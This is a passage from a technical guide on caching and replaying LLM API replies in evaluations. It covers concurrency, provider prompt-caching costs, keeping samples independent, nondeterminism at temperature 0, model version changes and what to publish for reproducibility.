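Deleting these unfinished replies and sampling again until each one fits biases the results towards short replies. Refusals are often shorter than detailed compliance, so in the running example this would make the model look safer than it is. If many replies are unfinished, it is better to repeat the whole run with a higher limit, even though the new `max_tokens` changes every cache key, so the run costs another $60. A pilot of 100 calls costs 60 cents and would usually reveal the problem before the full run.

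### Identical requests at the same time

Two tasks can make the same request at almost the same time, for example because the dataset contains a duplicate prompt or two experiments share a baseline. Without a lock, both tasks look for a stored reply, find none and call the API. The researcher pays twice, and the later reply overwrites the earlier one.

Paying twice is usually trivial, but overwriting a reply can cause confusion. One task has already used a reply that is no longer on disk. When the researcher reruns the analysis, that task reads the other reply, so the new chart may differ slightly from the first even though the code has not changed.

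The sketch prevents this with one lock per key. The task that arrives second waits until the first has written its file, then reads it. Requests with different keys don't wait for one another, so the locks don't slow the run. They only work within one Python program, so two scripts that share a cache folder can still duplicate a call. Preventing that requires a lock on the file itself or a database that handles locking. James Chua describes the cache in latteries as safe to use in parallel.

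### Replay

A replay reruns an experiment using only stored replies. Spark-LLM-Eval has a strict mode for this, which stops with an error on a cache miss instead of calling the API. Mitra intends it for changing metrics without paying for API calls. The sketch can support replays with one extra line before `call_api` that raises an exception when a replay setting is on.

Strict replay also exposes accidental changes. If a researcher finishes a run and immediately replays it, any cache miss means that something in the requests varies between runs. The researcher can easily find the cause by comparing the new request with the stored one line by line. In the ordinary mode, the only signs of the fault would be a slow rerun and extra API charges.

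A colleague who has the code and the cache folder can replay the study and recompute its charts without an account with the provider. Caching also let Tommy's team run their automatic tests without the API keys they had previously needed.

Replaying a run cannot detect stale replies, because a wrong reply under a matching key still counts as a hit. Researchers can test for stale replies by changing one setting at a time, such as the temperature or the system prompt, on a handful of prompts and checking that every call misses the cache.

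### Provider prompt caching

OpenAI and Anthropic offer prompt caching, which stores intermediate results instead of replies. The model calculates these results, known as key-value states, for each token as it reads a prompt. The provider keeps the states for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with exactly the same text. The model still writes a new reply, and OpenAI notes that two identical requests may therefore get different ones. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the feature has no effect on the output.

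The provider's prompt cache makes input cheaper and replies start sooner, but it can't recover a run's lost replies. In Inspect, `--cache` turns on the response cache, and `--cache-prompt` controls the provider's cache.

The providers charge much less to read a prompt's beginning from the cache than to write it there. The table gives their terms in late 2026, with prices as multiples of the ordinary input price.

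| | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Write, standard lifetime | 1.25 (5 minutes) | 1.25 (30 minutes) |
| Write, longer lifetime | 2 (1 hour) | 2.5 (12 hours) |
| Read | 0.1 for most models, 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.1 for most models, 0.05 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra |
| Shortest text it can cache | 512 tokens for the newest models | 1,024 tokens |
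| Do reads count towards rate limits? | No | Yes |

The running example's 500-token prompts are too short for either provider to cache. Anthropic charges the normal price for such prompts and returns no error, so the researcher has to check the token counts returned with each reply to see whether caching occurred.

Graders benefit more, because they usually receive the same long instructions every time. Suppose a grader has a 2,000-token rubric and receives 800 tokens of new material in each of 10,000 calls. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the input costs $56 without caching. If the researcher puts the rubric first and marks its end as the point to cache up to, the cost falls to about $18. Putting the new material first would lose the saving, since no two prompts would begin the same way. Marking the end of the whole prompt would raise the cost to $70, because Anthropic would write all 2,800 tokens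 to the cache on every call and never read them back.

The automatic settings can cause this mistake. Anthropic's automatic caching marks the last part of the prompt, and OpenAI's marks the end of the latest message. Inspect also adds a mark at the end of prompts to Claude, and UK AISI describes this mark as wasted when a grader has a fixed rubric and changing material. All three let the researcher mark the end of the rubric instead.

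Anthropic's cache by default keeps text for five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. A program that goes through 1,000 long prompts ten times at 100 calls per minute returns to each prompt after ten minutes, when the provider may already have deleted the cached text. Sending all ten requests for a prompt at once avoids this gap, but they could all miss the cache, because Anthropic makes the cached text available only once the first reply has started. The ten requests would then cost 12.5 times the price of processing the prompt once without caching, compared with 10 times if caching were off. If the program sends one request, waits for its reply to start and then sends the other nine, the total is 2.15 times at the usual price for cached reads.

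## Keeping samples independent and results reproducible

In the running example, the researcher wants ten samples of each prompt. If the cache key contains only the request, the first call stores a reply and the other nine read it back from disk. The results file then has 10,000 rows but only 1,000 separate replies.

Suppose the model refuses one of the prompts with probability *p* = 0.3. The refusal rate estimated from *n* independent samples has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For ten samples, this is √(0.21/10) = 0.145. One reply copied ten times is still one sample, so the standard error is √0.21 = 0.458.

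| | Ten independent samples | One reply copied ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Possible refusal rates | 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Standard error | 0.145 | 0.458 |
| Chance of at least one refusal | 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97 | 0.30 |

Copying one reply across all ten samples for a prompt doesn't bias the average over many prompts, so the headline figure looks plausible, but its error bar is too small. If all 1,000 prompts had a refusal probability of 0.3, the overall rate would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but an analysis that treated the 10,000 rows as independent would report 0.46. Copying distorts studies of rare behaviour more. If the model complies with each harmful request 1% of the time, ten independent samples per prompt would produce at least one harmful reply for about 96 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with about 10 if the replies were copied.

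The mistake may not show up in the first run. If the program has no locks, ten concurrent calls can each receive an independent reply, but only one reply stays on disk, and a rerun returns it for all ten calls. Counting the distinct replies to each prompt reveals the problem, because ten 300-token replies at an ordinary temperature should almost never be identical. One-word answers will repeat even when the samples are independent.

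### Three ways to store several replies

The simplest remedy is to include a sample number in the cache key, as in the earlier sketch. Inspect calls each pass over the dataset an epoch and includes the epoch number in its key, so ten epochs give ten separate replies to each prompt. A researcher who later wants twenty pays only for the ten new ones. Inspect's `per_epoch=False` setting removes the epoch number from the key, so different epochs reuse the same cached reply.

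An epoch number doesn't distinguish identical requests within the same pass. If the dataset contains a prompt twice, both copies get the same cached reply. A program that retries a failed step with an unchanged prompt will get the same failure each time. In custom code, the sample number should come from the loop over samples, not from a counter that goes up as requests arrive, because concurrent requests may arrive in a different order on the next run.

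*Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that does the numbering automatically. It keeps a list of replies for each combination of prompt and settings, and counts how many of them each namespace (a label for one experiment) has used. This way, an experiment never gets the same stored reply twice, but different experiments share as many replies as possible. Suppose experiment A asks for three replies to a prompt, and the library gets them from the API and stores them. If experiment B then asks for four, it gets the same three plus a new one. If A now asks for two more, it gets the fourth reply, which it hasn't used yet, and a fifth from the API.

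Potamitis and colleagues tested the library on five multi-step reasoning strategies, five tasks and three models, and it cut costs by about 25% on average. The savings depend on how often a strategy repeats a prompt. About 91% of RAP's prompts were duplicates, compared with 26% of ReAct's.

The savings were larger when several experiments shared a cache: 6-fold for trying out Tree of Thoughts settings, 2.5-fold for removing parts of another method one at a time, and 2-fold for comparing three different strategies. The running example would gain nothing from this reuse in a single run, because all ten replies to each prompt have to be new.

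Solution quality over ten runs was statistically indistinguishable with and without the library, but this is weak evidence that the samples were independent. When Potamitis and colleagues made the namespaces smaller, so that problems within one benchmark could share replies, average quality still did not detectably change. Sharing mainly affects the spread of results, which a comparison of averages can easily miss. The algorithm is a better reason to trust the library. During replays, however, the library guarantees the order in which it returns replies only if all concurrent requests fit into one batch.

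Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, object that a namespace never allows reuse within an experiment, which some programs need. In their design, Mnimi, the programmer wraps the model in one of two types. A Repeatable model reads the stored replies from the beginning at every call, and an Independent model continues from where the last call stopped. In their example, a program asks the model for a number between 1 and 1,000. The Repeatable model returns 131 when the program requests one reply, then 131 and 561 when it requests two. The Independent model returns 131 and 561 on the first call, then 452 and 980 on the second.

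SpecFix, a tool that repairs ambiguous descriptions of programming problems, needs both types. It proposes a new description, scores it by generating programs and tests from it, and keeps it if the score improves. The same description should always get the same score, so the scoring uses a Repeatable model. Each proposed repair has to be a fresh attempt, or the loop could keep trying one that already failed. A single Cache Saver namespace can't provide both repeatable scores and fresh repairs. A programmer could open a new namespace for every scoring, so this is mostly an inconvenience, but it would make mistakes more likely in a program with several nested loops.

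Dai and colleagues ran SpecFix on 100 problems with GPT-4.1 mini. The first run, with 20 programs and 10 tests per description, cost $1.10. Doubling the programs then cost $0.84 with cached replies and $1.68 without. Doubling the tests cost $0.11 instead of $1.36, and replaying a finished run cost nothing. Including the first run, caching cut the total cost of doubling the programs by 30%, from $2.78 to $1.94. Dai and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the cached and uncached runs drew different replies, so the exact ratios could vary. They also leave safe concurrent access to the cache for future work, a serious drawback for a study that makes 50 calls at once.

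For single-turn prompts, a sample number is enough. The distinction behind Mnimi is still useful because a safety study needs independent replies from the model under test but can usually reuse the grader's verdict on an identical reply. Reusing verdicts keeps scores stable but hides how often the grader's verdict on the same reply would change. The researcher can measure this by regrading a few hundred replies with fresh calls.

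### Comparing conditions that share replies

Sharing replies between conditions can make a comparison more precise. Suppose two graders each mark about 30% of replies as refusals and disagree on 2% of them. If both grade the same 1,000 replies, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. If each grades a separate set of 1,000, the standard error is about 2 points, because the two sets differ by chance. Potamitis and colleagues similarly argue that search strategies are easier to compare fairly if the model suggests the same next steps whenever the strategies reach the same point.

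Comparisons that share a baseline also share its sampling error. If a study compares two new system prompts with the same stored baseline, and that baseline happens to contain unusually few refusals, both prompts will seem to increase refusals. When all three rates have the same variance, the errors in the two differences have a correlation of 0.5, so two positive results are weaker evidence than two independent ones. Drawing a separate baseline for each comparison avoids this but costs more.

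Replies to different requests share no randomness, even if they have the same sample number. Pairing them by prompt removes differences in prompt difficulty, but not the chance variation in each reply. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a study of how models handle long inputs, pairs replies this way and treats this as cancelling most of the variation from temperature. That seems too optimistic, since the model samples the two replies in each pair separately. More samples per prompt would reduce the variation.

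### Repeating an analysis and replicating a finding

A colleague can check the analysis by replaying the cached responses. Every replay returns the same responses, so repeating it adds no information about the model, including whether it would give those responses again.

Dai and colleagues present caching as a response to the replication crisis in empirical computer science. Caching makes checking an analysis much cheaper, but replicating the finding requires new replies. These can differ from the old ones because of random sampling, how the provider runs the model, or changes to the model.

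### Variation at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 is supposed to remove random sampling by making the model pick the most likely token at every step. However, one stored reply at temperature 0 doesn't show how often the model would behave that way at a higher temperature. A model that refuses a prompt 30% of the time at temperature 1 might comply every time at temperature 0, and the measured refusal rate would be zero.

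The replies can still vary. Computers round decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how the server splits up its sums, and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

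Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified changing server load as the main reason replies vary at temperature 0. The company ran a large open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies, according to *GYROval* (2026). When the code did its sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, but commercial APIs do not guarantee this.

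Rounding also affects runs at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much commercial models' answers vary when a request is repeated. He sent 70 prompts about medical devices to seven models, each through two routes, such as the Claude API and Amazon Bedrock, and repeated every request five times on each of two days. The models had to choose a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied". The label changed for at least one prompt in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and route. Within one day, the number of prompts affected ranged from 0 to 18.

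Most of this was probably ordinary sampling. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without reasoning first. Its label changed on 4 of the 70 prompts through the Claude API and on none through Bedrock. Five repeats are too few to call a model stable. Suzuki calculates that seeing no changes on a prompt only rules out a change rate above 45% per run for that prompt.

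Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own server with eight requests at a time. With batch-invariant code, all 350 replies matched those from an earlier run. Without it, the full reply varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on 5. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic pipeline, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results, but this part of the experiment is still convincing because he changed only one setting.

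Some services accept a temperature setting without reporting that it has no effect. OpenAI's API returns an error when a request sets the temperature for a reasoning model, but *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that the same request succeeds through the routing service OpenRouter. A saved temperature of 0 may therefore not be the one the model used. The program in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* handles rejections well by retrying without the setting and recording the value that applied.

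### When the model behind a name changes

Some model names are aliases that point to the provider's latest version. UK AISI gives `gpt-5.5` as an example and recommends the dated name `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` for cached runs. If an alias switches to a new version while a 10,000-call run is paused after 7,000 calls, the results will mix 7,000 replies from the old version with 3,000 from the new one under the same name.

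Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, undated names such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` refer to one fixed version. For earlier models, an undated name such as `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, and the dated name is fixed. Even with a fixed version, changes to Anthropic's safety classifiers, request routing or sampling code can occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. Studies that measure refusals could be particularly sensitive to classifier changes.

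Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which shift when a provider changes the model or how the model is run. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details and two did not answer, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It costs an estimated $0.14 per endpoint per year, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it requires.

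*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first audit, the providers had retired two of the four models, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth kept its name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities was about four fifths of its original size. The successor models also favoured these founders, so the direction of the finding replicated but its size did not.

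Cache expiry offers some protection against outdated replies, but it can also damage a study. By default, Inspect treats stored replies as expired after one week, even though it doesn't delete them during a short project. Rerunning the analysis on the eighth day therefore calls the API again, which adds to the bill and can change the chart. For a study, it is better to use a fixed model name and set `expiry=None`. The researcher should also use `INSPECT_CACHE_DIR` to put the cache in the project folder, because the default location is the system's folder for temporary application data.

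### What to save and publish

A reader needs enough material to repeat the analysis and, if the model still exists, to collect new replies:

- the dated or otherwise fixed model name, the provider and the route
- all prompts, including system prompts and tool definitions
- the settings the program sent, and any that the provider rejected or ignored
- the version of the code and of the packages it uses
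- every raw reply, with its sample number, date, stop reason and request ID

The program should also save the model identifier that the provider returns with each reply. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a test of AI-written code, did this for all five of its models. The R package LLMR automatically logs the identifier, the full request, the reply and the timing, but never API keys (*Reproducibility and cost*). Safety researchers may need to withhold replies that contain dangerous instructions, but they can still publish the grades and share the text with other researchers on request.

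Before publishing, the researcher should repeat the main result with new API calls. Using sample numbers 10 to 19 instead of 0 to 9 in the sketch makes every call miss the cache and keeps the original replies. For the running example, this costs another $60. If the model refuses 30% of the time overall and hasn't changed, the two refusal rates should differ by no more than about 1.3 percentage points in 95% of cases. A single new sample of each prompt costs $6 and raises that margin to about 3 points, which is still small enough to detect a large change. It is best not to wait, because the notice periods Facchini found for changing or retiring a model ranged from six months to none.
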